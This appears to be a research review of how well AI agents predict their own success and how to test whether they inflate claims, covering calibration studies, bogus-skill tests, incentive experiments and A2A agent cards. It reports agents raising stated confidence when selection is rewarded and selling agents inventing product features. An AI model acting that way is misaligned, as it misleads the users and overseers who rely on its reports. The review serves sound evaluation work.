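| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | .54 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | .58 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | .52 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | .54 |

The AUROC column uses the confidence that people and chatbots stated for each answer. With two more studies included, on football results and the Oscars, the chatbots' AUROCs ranged from .48 to .76. Barkan and colleagues describe the AUROCs in their own experiments as comparable.

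Gemini recognised fewer than one in twenty sketches, but afterwards estimated that it had recognised more than fourteen in twenty. Its confidence in its answers was far too high overall, but tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Its AUROC was .74, about the same as ChatGPT's, though this figure is imprecise (95% interval .62 to .85) because Gemini gave so few correct answers.

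In Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University article about a study done there, Cash said that people adjusted their estimates after the task while the models "tended, if anything, to get more overconfident". The detailed results are more mixed. Cash and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the true score, whether too high or too low. Across the ten combinations of chatbot and task, this error was larger after the task in six, almost unchanged in one and smaller in three, all with Claude models. People clearly improved only on the sketches. On the obscure facts they became underconfident, guessing afterwards that they had done worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

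The two quizzes also don't show that chatbots judge their own knowledge better than people do. People scored about as well as they would have by guessing, so they had almost no basis for telling which of their answers were right. Claude Sonnet 3.5 got 16 of the 22 obscure facts right, so its confidence could reflect real knowledge. On the sketches, people and ChatGPT did equally well, and their AUROCs were nearly equal.

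In the football study, Cash and colleagues found an AUROC of .52 when they pooled the predictions of 502 people, but .62 when they calculated it for each person separately and averaged the results. People use the scale differently, so pooling their numbers hides some of what each person knows. The separate figures are less reliable because each person predicted only 12 to 16 games, but the same thing happened with the Oscars, where the AUROC rose from .58 to .68.

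A user's own sense of which tasks an agent will get wrong may not help much either. On the sketches, people and ChatGPT were overconfident about the same words (a correlation of .91), but on the obscure facts, people's overconfidence correlated at most .11 with any chatbot's. A question that misleads people may be easy for a model, and vice versa.

### What is known about the newest models

These experiments tested models much older than the leading ones in December 2026, which include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Cash and colleagues collected their last results in March 2025.

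There are recent figures for something related, which is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines to answer 20, its rate is 50%.

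Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in a November 2026 article, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. Its late October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These figures measure behavior rather than stated ability, because nobody asked the models how likely they were to be right. A model might guess an answer but report only 20% confidence in it if asked. That number would be useful, but the guess would mislead a user who didn't ask for it.

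A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is good at the job, either. A model can get a low rate by declining most of the questions it can't answer, even if it answers few correctly. On Artificial Analysis' current list, the third lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, because it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, out of the 21% it didn't get right.

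A model that usually answers a factual question when it has no answer may also accept jobs it can't do, so a high rate on Artificial Analysis' test gives someone choosing an agent a reason to doubt a plain yes. This is a guess, because answering a factual question is different from taking on an hour of work, and the test doesn't compare the two.

FutureSearch's *measuring ai self awareness* studied how somewhat older models handle uncertainty when predicting real-world events. The best forecasting agent it studied tended to assume its prediction had turned out wrong and look for reasons why before settling on a number. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely did this explicitly. If they also rarely do it when predicting their own success, that is another reason to ask them for the most likely cause of failure.

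None of these studies measured how well Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 predict their own success on agent tasks. They may not be as overconfident as the older models. Claude Fable 5 was clearly underconfident in Lee's handwriting test. The maximum possible overconfidence also falls as success rates rise, because an agent that succeeds on 97% of its tasks can overestimate its success rate by at most three percentage points. Its user would still want to know which tasks will fail.

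### Training a model to forecast its own results

If overconfidence comes from training, different training might remove it. Earlier methods rewarded a model for accurate confidence in a single answer or in its next step. These methods are hard to apply to long tasks, where many steps can lead to success and nobody can say which was correct. In October 2026, Hathidara published a method that uses only the final outcome.

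The agent first attempts the same task six times. At every step, it writes down its next action and its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the attempt will succeed. When an attempt finishes, the program running the task records a success (1) or a failure (0) without human grading, and every step of the attempt gets that result as its label.

Each step then earns a reward for its confidence, c, given the outcome, Y:

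reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

This score is one minus the squared error used in the Brier score. Suppose two of the six attempts succeed. If the agent always says 90%, it scores .99 on each success and .19 on each failure, an average of .46. If it always says 0%, it averages .67. The best single number is 33%, its actual success rate, which averages .78. An agent can do better by giving higher numbers to the attempts that will succeed.

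Training then compares each step with the other attempts in its group:

advantage = (outcome − group's average outcome) + (reward − group's average reward)

The method adjusts the model to make steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative advantage less likely. It also gives small rewards for writing the confidence in the right format and for spreading the confidence numbers out, so that they don't all end up at 0 or 100. Hathidara's main training run repeated this for 120 rounds, each with six attempts at four tasks.

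A slight worry is that an agent could, in principle, learn to fail predictably. Suppose the group's average reward is .60 and an attempt fails after the agent gave itself a 10% chance of success. Leaving out the small extra rewards, the attempt's advantage is (0 − .33) + (.99 − .60), or +.06. Training therefore makes the steps in that failed attempt a little more likely, because the agent predicted the failure. Agents didn't learn to fail predictably in the main test, where success rates were 20% before training and 19% to 20% after.

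Hathidara mainly tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household chores. Over the first three steps of each attempt, training with four versions of the reward raised AUROC from .69 to between .74 and .79. A control that rewarded only correct formatting raised it to .71, a gain that could be due to chance. At the first step, AUROC rose from .56 to between .64 and .70. This may be the most useful result, because the untrained agent could barely predict its success at that point. In one check with random variation switched off, it gave exactly 50% as its chance of success on all 64 tasks.

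The agent had learned to recognise sooner which tasks it would fail. It did not get better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which was the test Hathidara had chosen in advance. The training also did not help much with choosing which tasks to take on, the decision that matters most to a user. If the agent took on only the half of the tasks where its early confidence was highest, it succeeded on 36% of them before training and 35% to 36% after. The improvement showed up in individual steps. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

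Results elsewhere were uneven. In TextWorld, a text adventure, the trained agent did get better at telling good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps, and its success rate rose from 15% to 26%. In WebShop, the simulated shopping site, too few attempts succeeded to judge. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, improved from .70 to .73 on the household chores.

Hathidara also trained the 7B model on recordings of earlier attempts, which takes fewer resources than having it act. AUROC rose from .52 to .68 for the household game, from .58 to .72 for the adventure and from .46 to .85 for the shopping site. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored .79, .86 and .80 on the same recordings, beating the trained agent on the first two tasks. Some of the agent's gain remained after allowing for step number and length. On the shopping site, six reward formulas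 gave similar AUROCs, between .82 and .88, while training on the task without any reward for confidence gave .56.

These are small models from 2024 playing text games, and each version of the live training ran only once. Hathidara trained a separate copy of the model for each game, so the results don't show whether an agent that has learned to predict its failures at household chores would also predict them better in a login service. Providers could run this training, but few users of commercial agents could, since it requires access to the model's weights. A buyer offered an agent with "calibrated confidence" has reason to ask which tasks the provider trained it on.

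## How to find out whether an agent inflates its claims

In most of the experiments described so far, nobody gained anything from a high forecast. But when someone is choosing between agents, the one that sounds more capable is likely to get the work. Evaluators can use two tests to see whether an agent inflates its claims when there is something to gain. They can ask it about skills that do not exist, and they can ask for the same forecast with and without an incentive to aim high.

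### Honest error and inflation

An agent's self-report can be too high because the agent misjudges the task. In that case, the report should be about equally high whether or not anything depends on it. Inflation is how much higher the report gets when a high report brings a reward.

This definition does not require an intention to deceive. Ramsay (2003), in *Score Inflation on Biodata and Situational Judgment Inventory Items*, uses "inflation" instead of "faking" even for people, because the line between honest and dishonest answers is hard to draw. With agents, it may not even be clear who is inflating the claims. If a provider has told its model never to turn down work, the model is following instructions when it says yes, and the provider gets the money.

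The difference between error and inflation matters most to a user who recalibrates forecasts. Suppose an agent forecasts 75% on average in a test with nothing at stake but completes 40% of the tasks, so the user learns to subtract 35 points. If the agent is then told that the highest forecast wins the contract, and says 95%, the corrected figure is 60%, which is still 20 points too high. The user could correct for the original 35 points, but not for the extra 20, which appeared only when the forecast mattered. An agent may also understate its ability when that pays, so a shift in either direction is a reason to trust its reports less.

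### Bogus items in hiring

A bogus item is a question about a skill, tool or concept that does not exist. An employer hides a few among real questions, and anyone who reports experience with them is making a false claim. Bing and Davison give "matrixing solvency files" and "dusting votres" as examples in *Measuring Faking Using the Overclaiming Instrument*.

In 1984, Anderson, Warner and Spencer published a study of bogus items, which ask people about skills or equipment that don't exist. They also compared clerical applicants' self-ratings with a typing test. The same year, Pannone asked applicants for an electrician's job about a nonexistent piece of equipment to identify fakers, whose self-ratings were a poorer guide to their test scores. In *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)*, Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2019) report that in both studies, and in another from 2009, people who claimed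 bogus items did worse on objective tests of performance.

Bogus items of this kind have to match the job, so someone must write new ones for every vacancy. In 2003 Paulhus and colleagues described a more general version, the overclaiming questionnaire. It asks people to rate how familiar they are with 150 names and terms from fields such as history, literature and science. Most are real, such as "hydroponics", but 30 are made up, such as "cholarine".

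Studies disagreed about whether a general questionnaire could catch applicants who were faking. Dunlop and colleagues suspected this was because some of the questionnaires had nothing to do with the job. They had 252 people fill in one questionnaire on topics relevant to an accounts clerk's job and another on irrelevant academic topics. People completed both once under instructions to be honest and once as if applying for the job. When they imagined applying, overclaiming rose by .75 of a standard deviation on the relevant questionnaire and by .43 on the irrelevant one. Applicants exaggerate most where they think it will help them, so an employer testing for exaggeration should invent skills that sound useful for the job.

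These participants were only pretending to apply. Dunlop and colleagues then ran an experiment with a real but very short job. People filled in a questionnaire about politics for research, and about three weeks later 294 of them filled it in again to apply for a well-paid task that supposedly needed political knowledge. Everyone who applied got the job, and the 259 who did it had overclaimed by .38 of a standard deviation more in their applications than in the research questionnaire. The job paid a dollar for each opinion they gave on eight political propositions, one of which was meaningless. The instructions were to skip any proposition they did not know enough about. People who had overclaimed more in their applications were more likely to give an opinion on the meaningless one.

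Their opinions on four obscure but real propositions were still no worse than other people's. The applicants who wrote good opinions were those who best separated real terms from invented ones on the questionnaire. Bogus items can therefore measure both how readily someone claims knowledge and how much they have, but only the second predicted the quality of the work in this experiment.

People also claim to know some made-up things when they have no reason to. Dunlop and colleagues think that a term people have never seen can feel familiar. In Ramsay's study, students who claimed made-up experiences scored slightly higher on openness to experience, and Ramsay suggests that some of them had interpreted the item loosely to include something they had done. A single false claim is therefore poor evidence of inflation, much weaker than a rise in false claims between honest and job-seeking conditions.

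### Bogus items for agents

Language models also accept things that don't exist as real. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 concepts by recombining parts of real ones, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They kept only concepts that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each concept existed, and also asked questions that assumed it did, about what it meant, when it began or where it came from.

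Six small open models treated an invented concept as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. More capable models showed the same gap. On a smaller set of invented terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly answered 6% of the questions about existence and 42% of those about meaning. Larger models did not necessarily do better. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters invented meanings for 51% of these terms, compared with 26% for one with 8 billion.

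The usual way of asking about a skill also assumes that the subject of the skill exists. "How well can you configure the Quorvane login library?" falsely assumes there is such a library. If Jung and Gonen's result also holds for skills, this question should produce more false claims than "Is there a Quorvane login library?" would. It is the better test because a real client would ask it that way. But Jung and Gonen asked about facts, not skills, and gave the models no incentive to make false claims. Their results show that models often accept a false premise, which is honest error as far as anyone can tell.

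Jung and Gonen also found that the models that rejected the most invented concepts tended to reject more real ones. An agent that denies knowing anything unfamiliar would look honest in a test made up only of bogus items, so the test needs real skills too. Models also treated invented concepts much as they treated rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented concepts correlated at .78 with the rate for rare real concepts, but only at .31 with the rate for common ones. An agent's answers to bogus items may therefore be better evidence about its claims to know an obscure database tool than about its claims to know Python.

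For the login service, a user could list 50 skills that the job might require and invent 50 more that look similar. Each invented name needs a web search, because some will be real. In one of Jung and Gonen's checks, a search flagged 4.6% of their supposedly invented concepts as real. The names also shouldn't closely resemble those of real tools, since a model may treat the name as a typo and answer about the real tool without saying so. Asking about each skill in a fresh session is safer than sending the whole list, because a long run of strange names could reveal that it is a test.

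Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with a search tool often reject invented concepts, probably because the search finds nothing. The user should test the agent with the tools it will have in actual use, but a good score may then reflect the search tool more than the model's own caution.

### Scoring the answers

Researchers score bogus items with two numbers from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. Sensitivity is how well the answers separate real skills from invented ones. Bias is how readily the respondent says yes to either. With z standing for the point on a standard bell curve that has a given share of the curve below it, the formulas are

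sensitivity = z(share of real skills claimed) − z(share of invented skills claimed)

bias = −½ × [z(share of real skills claimed) + z(share of invented skills claimed)]

Suppose an agent claims 90% of the real skills and 40% of the invented ones. The z for 90% is 1.28 and the z for 40% is −0.25, so sensitivity is 1.53 and bias is about −0.51. A negative bias means the agent tends to say yes. Dunlop and colleagues, like others who study overclaiming, reverse the sign so that a higher number means more overclaiming. Anyone comparing results has to check which sign convention each study uses.

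The table compares this agent, A, with three other invented ones.

| Agent | Real skills claimed | Invented skills claimed | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| B | 78% | 22% | 1.54 | 0.00 |
| C | 98% | 90% | 0.77 | −1.67 |
| D | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |

A and B are equally good at telling real skills from invented ones, but A says yes more often. C claims nearly everything, so its claims are almost no evidence that a skill is real. D says no to many real skills, but the skills it does claim are very likely to be real.

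If an agent claims none of the invented skills, or all of the real ones, z is infinite and the formulas fail. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of claims and 1 to the number of items, so that 0 out of 50 becomes 0.5 out of 51, or about 1%.

Small tests give imprecise estimates here too. If agent A had claimed 8 of 20 invented skills, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from 19% to 64%. Even with its rate for real skills fixed at 90%, its bias could be anywhere from about −0.20 to −0.82. With 40 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 30% and 50%. Asking about more invented skills takes almost no effort, since nobody has to perform or grade any tasks, so there is little reason to stop at 20.

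A high sensitivity shows that the agent recognises which skills exist, but it may recognise a real tool without being able to use it. A user who has already tested the agent can add a third group to the list, real skills that it has failed at. If the agent claims those as often as the skills it has passed, its claims are not evidence of its ability, however well it spots invented skills.

### The same question with something to gain

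Bogus items reveal false claims but not why the agent makes them. To find out why, the user has to change what the agent stands to gain and keep everything else the same. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, did this with agents competing to be selected.

Zhou and colleagues used 200 questions that required searching the web. For each question, six agents built on three models (two small Qwen models and DeepSeek V4 Pro) found documents and reported how confident they were that the documents were relevant. A coordinating program would use only the two most confident agents. The researchers then kept the documents, the evidence and each agent's original confidence fixed, and asked the same model to report its confidence again under different rewards. The models had no tool for working out which report would earn the highest reward.

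| Reward described to the model | Average change in confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | (baseline) | 0% |
| For being selected | +.218 | 95.8% |
| For being selected and for accuracy | +.070 | 51.6% |

The last column counts only agents whose original confidence ranked them outside the top two. When being selected earned a reward, nearly all of them reported confidence high enough to be selected. Their documents were no better than before, so a user who relied on these reports would have been choosing agents based on inflated numbers.

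A neutral repeat is needed as a baseline because a model's answers vary from one report to the next. Even with no reward, the second report differed from the original by .185 on average. Without the baseline, some of that variation could have been mistaken for inflation or could have hidden it.

These models inflated their claims in response to a description of a reward they had no use for. That is weaker evidence than inflation without any prompting, but it is enough to worry someone hiring an agent, because a provider writes the agent's instructions and can easily tell it that winning work is valuable.

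A user can run a simple version of this test with the slow sales report and, say, 39 similar jobs. For each job, the user asks for a forecast in a fresh session, with a note that the forecast is for the records and won't affect who gets the work. In another fresh session, the note says that the agent with the highest forecast will get the job. Repeating the neutral question shows how much the forecasts vary when the note stays the same. If the differences between each job's two forecasts have a standard deviation of 15 points across the 40 jobs, an average rise of about 5 points or more is unlikely to be chance.

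Two invented agents show how to read the results.

| Agent | Forecast for the records | Forecast to win the job | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 76% | 45% |
| B | 50% | 85% | 45% |

In the neutral condition, B is far better calibrated than A, with an error of 5 points compared with 30. But when the job depends on the answer, B overstates its chances by 40 points and A by 31. A correction learned from neutral forecasts would therefore work for A but fail badly for B. So the advice to collect past forecasts under the conditions in which they will be used applies to incentives too.

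Good calibration in a neutral test may leave more room for inflation. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, a program chose the report that would maximize each agent's payoff. DeepSeek's original confidence was much more accurate than that of the Qwen models, but its reports moved furthest from its original confidence, by .668 on average compared with about .2 for the Qwen models. Zhou and colleagues warn against concluding that DeepSeek is more strategic, because the distance depends on how far below the cutoff an agent started. An agent that honestly reports low confidence in poor work starts further below the cutoff, so it has more room to raise its reports.

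### Why rewarding accuracy is not enough

An obvious remedy is to reward agents for accurate forecasts, as Hathidara's training did, by paying less when the squared error is larger. This works if the forecast affects nothing else. An agent that believes its chance of success is q and reports r has an expected squared error of

q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The agent can't change q(1 − q), and it makes the rest zero by reporting exactly what it believes.

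The reward stops working when the forecast also decides who gets the job. Let d be the overstatement, r − q, let η be the weight on accuracy, and let b be the value of being selected. Overstating costs the agent ηd² on average. If it is enough to win selection, it also gains b. Overstating therefore pays whenever

b > ηd²

If b = .04 and η = 1, an agent gains from any overstatement under 20 points that wins it the job, because the square root of .04 is .20. An agent that believes its chance of success is 60%, but needs to report 75% to be chosen, loses .15², or .0225, in accuracy and gains .04. If it needed to report 85%, it would lose .25², or .0625, and would do better to report 60%.

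A heavier penalty shrinks the range below the cutoff in which an agent gains by exaggerating. Quadrupling η only halves that range, from 20 points to 10, and multiplying η by 16 reduces it to 5. Zhou and colleagues prove that no finite penalty eliminates the range, because an agent just below the cutoff can cross it with a tiny overstatement and get the whole gain for almost no penalty.

In the experiment, selection was worth 1 and η was also 1, so an agent would have gained from any overstatement that got it selected. Only about half of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff, so the models took less advantage of this than they could have. In a separate experiment with the same reward for accuracy, the models saw their rivals' reports and could use a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report. There, 75.3% crossed the cutoff. Agents that are better at working out which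 reports raise their payoff may need stronger safeguards than these models did.

### Payments that take away the gain

Agents inflate their claims because they gain from being selected, so the platform can try to cancel that gain. In the simpler of two schemes that Zhou and colleagues tested, the platform charges each selected agent exactly what selection is worth to it, then pays every agent for accuracy. Selection no longer brings a net gain, so an honest report earns the most.

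Their own scheme adds two payments. A selected agent also earns money if its work is good, and it pays for the loss it causes by taking another agent's place. Suppose there is one job, a rival has reported 60%, and an agent believes its own chance is 50%. If it reports 65% and wins, it can expect to earn .50 from its work but must pay .60 for displacing the rival, so it expects to lose .10, plus .0225 for inaccuracy. Under the simpler scheme, it would lose only the .0225. The larger loss guards against agents that calculate their payoffs imperfectly.

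Both schemes nearly eliminated the distortion when agents had the payoff tool. The average gap between reported and original confidence was .325 with the ordinary reward for accuracy, .007 with the simpler scheme and .014 with the more elaborate one. The share of eligible agents that crossed the cutoff fell from 75.3% to 2.1% and 0.8%, respectively. Zhou and colleagues did not test the schemes on models without the tool, so an agent that only reads a description of these payments may not respond as well.

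The schemes also depend on conditions that few markets meet. The platform has to know exactly what selection is worth to each agent. When Zhou and colleagues simulated an error of 5% in that value, the more elaborate scheme reproduced the honest selection only 46.5% of the time, and the simpler one about 15%. A provider that wins a contract may also gain a reference, useful data or a long-term customer, and a platform can hardly estimate the value of all this to within 5%. Agents must also care only about their average payoff in the current round, and they must not collude.

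Somebody also has to check the work, including that of agents that were not selected. The platform can check a random sample and scale up the payments to match, but this makes the payments erratic. They varied 15 to 30 times as much when one candidate in ten was checked as when all of them were. For web documents that already exist, checking the unselected ones is easy. For a repair to a login service, every agent would have to do the job, and the user could then simply compare the repairs.

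### Sellers that invent product features

A platform often can't check claims and learns about false ones only through complaints. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, a separate study from the household simulation described earlier, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether complaints could keep selling agents honest. Models wrote listings for real products while competing with other sellers. They saw only some of each product's true features and could leave the gaps or fill them. Yang and colleagues counted an added feature as an invention if the product's full record did not support it.

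Telling the sellers to be honest did little. Under competitive pressure, they still invented 63% to 80% of the features they added. Rewording the instruction helped noticeably only when it described how lying would damage the seller's reputation, and then only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When four models acted as buyers and chose between an honest listing and one with invented features, each picked the dishonest one at least 80% of the time.

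Yang and colleagues then penalized lying. Complaints lowered a seller's reputation, which reduced its sales. A low level of complaints carried no penalty, so that honest sellers did not suffer for a few mistaken ones. By itself, the penalty barely changed how much the sellers invented. They invented less when, after a drop in reputation, they also received a short note telling them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have hurt them. The note did not mention honesty. With the lesson kept in memory, the share of inventions fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that invented most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

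Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because the sellers lied freely when there was no penalty and held back when lying lost them sales. The evidence for this interpretation is mixed. A generic note sent at the same moments had no effect, so the sellers were not reacting to just any interruption. But they also report that when the note about reputation appeared in every round, sellers became more honest even if lying carried no penalty. The reminder itself may therefore have caused much of the change, and the lost sales may mainly have determined when it appeared. Someone who relies on bad reviews to discipline an agent should at least make sure the agent receives them in a form it can use.

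These models were describing products, and an agent may behave differently when it describes its own skills. Their task was closer to writing a provider's entry in an agent directory, where false claims can also win business and buyers may struggle to check them.

### When inflation changes the choice

Like ordinary overconfidence, inflation doesn't harm a ranking if every candidate inflates equally. The damage depends on how much inflation differs between candidates, and on whether the weaker ones inflate more. For example, if three agents would honestly forecast 80%, 70% and 60%, and only the weakest adds 30 points, it moves from last place to first.

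Studies of people disagree about how much harm inflated claims do. Ramsay gave about 360 first-year college students two tests that colleges might use in admissions, one on their past experiences and one on what they would do in difficult situations. Ramsay offered some students a small cash reward for high scores, coached some, and warned some against answering dishonestly. Coaching and the cash reward raised scores, but the inflation did not lower the tests' validity. Ramsay also tried three ways of correcting the selection, including one based on bogus items, but none changed how well the selected students performed.

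That finding is weaker than it sounds. Scores on the questionnaire about past experiences were unrelated to grades or absences to begin with, so inflation could not have made them less valid. The students were also already at college, and a little cash is a much smaller temptation to inflate than a place at the college of one's choice.

Bing and Davison describe a 2011 experiment by Bing and colleagues in which correcting for overclaiming did help. A group of 208 students answered as if they were applying to a university they wanted to attend. How hard they said they strive to achieve correlated .47 with how many invented terms they claimed to know. Overclaiming alone did not predict their later grades, but taking it into account made the claims about striving a better predictor, and together the two explained an extra 4.4% of the variation in grades. In Bing and Davison's example, two applicants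 have the same test scores and report the same drive to achieve. The predicted grade average is 3.56 for the applicant who claims to know few invented terms and 3.31 for the one who claims to know many.

In the group that answered for research instead of admission, the same correction did nothing. Correcting for inflation can help only if candidates inflate to different degrees and their self-reports have some validity. Both conditions are uncertain for agents. A user with enough past results can check whether the correction helps by predicting performance from the forecasts alone, and then from the forecasts plus the bias score from a bogus-item test. If the second prediction is no better on new tasks, the bias score isn't worth using as a correction, but it can still be a reason to test a particular agent more carefully.

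### Asking for supporting detail

Employers can also try to prevent inflation by asking applicants to back up their answers, for example by naming the teams they say they have often led. In laboratory studies this lowered scores by as much as .8 of a standard deviation, but those participants had little at stake and may have claimed less just to avoid writing.

Levashina, Morgeson and Campion (2012), in *Tell Me Some More*, tested whether asking for detail reduces exaggeration among 16,304 people applying for professional jobs with the US government. Each applicant received one experimental question, chosen at random, either with or without a request for detail. The request lowered scores by only .16 of a standard deviation. It lowered them more when an employer could not check the answer, such as how often others relied on the applicant in stressful situations (.27), than when it could,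 such as how many new colleagues the applicant had helped (.09). The employer had warned everyone that it might verify their answers, which may already have discouraged exaggeration.

Lower scores are not necessarily more accurate. Levashina and colleagues had no data on how the applicants later performed, so they could not test whether the detail made the answers predict performance better. Some applicants may have lowered their answers because they were tired or couldn't remember an example.

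Asking for examples probably works on people because inventing a convincing one takes effort and feels risky, but a language model can write one in seconds. Jung and Gonen examined 64 replies in which models had correctly declined to answer about an invented concept, and found that 11 still contained false information about something else. An agent asked to describe three similar faults it has fixed may therefore make up three plausible ones, especially if it keeps no record of earlier jobs.

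Detail is more useful when the user can check it outside the conversation. For the login service, the user could ask the agent to name the files it expects to change and a test that fails now but should pass after the repair. If a file doesn't exist or the test already passes, the user learns within minutes that the claim is weak. For past work, the user could ask to see the record of the change and the test results. An agent that gives correct details may still fail to fix the fault, but these checks let the user catch some empty claims before paying for any work.

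## Self-declared skills in agent directories

When one agent chooses another for a job, it may rely only on the skills that the provider has listed on an agent card, without asking whether the other agent can do it.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard for these cards and for handing over the work. Google released it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations support the protocol, and Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant with agents inside other companies' apps.

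### How one agent finds and chooses another

Suppose the user with the broken login service has a coordinating agent, which assigns work to other agents. It first needs some candidates' agent cards. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives three ways to get them. A provider can put the card at a fixed address on its own website, a catalogue can collect cards for agents to search, or a person can give the coordinating agent a card directly. There is no standard catalogue, so each catalogue's operator decides which agents to admit and whether to check them.

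The coordinating agent then reads the cards and chooses mainly by the skills field, though most of a card covers how to connect to the agent. Each skill must have an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords, and it can include sample requests. The specification describes skills as behaviors the agent is "likely to succeed at". Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a shortened version of the format, uses "highly likely". Neither sets a minimum success rate or requires evidence, so two providers can list the same skill even if one's agent succeeds 95% of the time and the other's 60%.

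Finally, the coordinating agent picks a candidate. Often its language model reads the descriptions and decides without human review, which gives agents with well-written descriptions an advantage. Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, describes the sample requests as "closer to product copy than to documentation". Models may be easily persuaded by such copy, since the models acting as buyers in Yang and colleagues' experiment usually preferred product listings with invented features to honest ones.

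The skills on a card can also be very broad. Atlassian's *Agent skills* describes the skills of its assistant, Rovo, as general categories of task that it handles through ordinary language. Such a category is useful for finding candidate agents, but it is hard to say what result would disprove the claim that an agent has the skill.

Open directories are still small. In *We Have All the Cards* (2026), Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 public cards. Their search could not count cards in private catalogues, where companies that already know each other may do much of their business. In *The A2A Standard* (2026), the consultancy API Evangelist found cards from 65 organisations, but software following the standard could read a card from only ten of them. A provider that publishes a faulty card gets no error message, and nothing in the process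 catches a false skill either.

### What a card establishes

Here is an invented card for an agent that repairs login services. It leaves out the web addresses and connection settings that a real card needs.

```json
{
  "name": "Login Repair Agent",
  "provider": { "organization": "Example Repairs Ltd" },
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "skills": [{
    "id": "fix-login-fault",
    "name": "Fix login faults",
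    "description": "Finds the cause of login errors and returns a tested patch.",
    "tags": ["login", "authentication", "debugging"],
    "examples": ["Users see an error after resetting their password."]
  }],
  "signatures": ["(a long string of characters)"]
}
```

| Field | What a reader learns from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The name the publisher gives itself | Whether that company really published the card |
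| Version | The provider's own number for this release | Which model is running, and whether it has changed |
| Skill description | Which requests the provider invites | How often they succeed, and what "tested" means |
| Tags | Which searches will find the agent | Whether it is better than others with the same tags |
| Examples | The kind of job the provider has in mind | Whether the agent has ever done one |
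| Signature | That the text is unchanged since someone with a particular key signed it | Whether the text is true |

The signature is optional. To make one, the provider puts the card into a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same text, and computes the signature from that text and a secret key. The coordinating agent rebuilds the text, fetches the matching public key and uses it to check the signature against the text. The check fails if anyone has changed the skill description since the provider signed it.

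A signature proves who published a card only if the public key comes from a trustworthy place. A signature can include the address of its own key, so an impostor could put a famous company's name on a card, sign it with their own key and point to that key, and the check would succeed. A careful client keeps a list of keys it already trusts. Even then, as Ghumare notes in the second part of the guide, it has to decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

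With a trusted key, a signature shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it, but not that the card's claims are true. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues warn that a correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims. If Example Repairs signs a card saying that its agent fixes every login fault, the signature proves only that Example Repairs said so. That is of some use in a dispute, because the company can't easily deny the claim later, but it doesn't help predict whether the repair will work.

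### Choosing by claimed quality

A directory could also publish a quality score for each agent. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated what happens when agents supply these scores themselves. The simulation had ten agents with true quality between .45 and .95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, and three exaggerated by .35 to .45, enough to make their claimed scores the highest. A program then assigned 100 tasks by each of three rules.

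| How the program chose | Average quality of the work |
|---|---|
| At random | .68 |
| Highest claimed quality | .55 |
| Highest attested quality | .95 |

An attested claim is backed by a named outside party's test, but the simulation contained no such tests. In the attested condition, the program used the true quality that Prakash had assigned to each agent, so it always found the best one, and the setup guaranteed the .95. A real test would have some error, might cover slightly different tasks and could be out of date.

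The poor result for claimed quality also follows from the set-up. A program that always picks the agent with the highest claim keeps picking an exaggerator, while one that picks at random gets roughly the average quality of the pool. Choosing by claims is therefore worse than choosing at random whenever the agent with the highest claim is worse than average.

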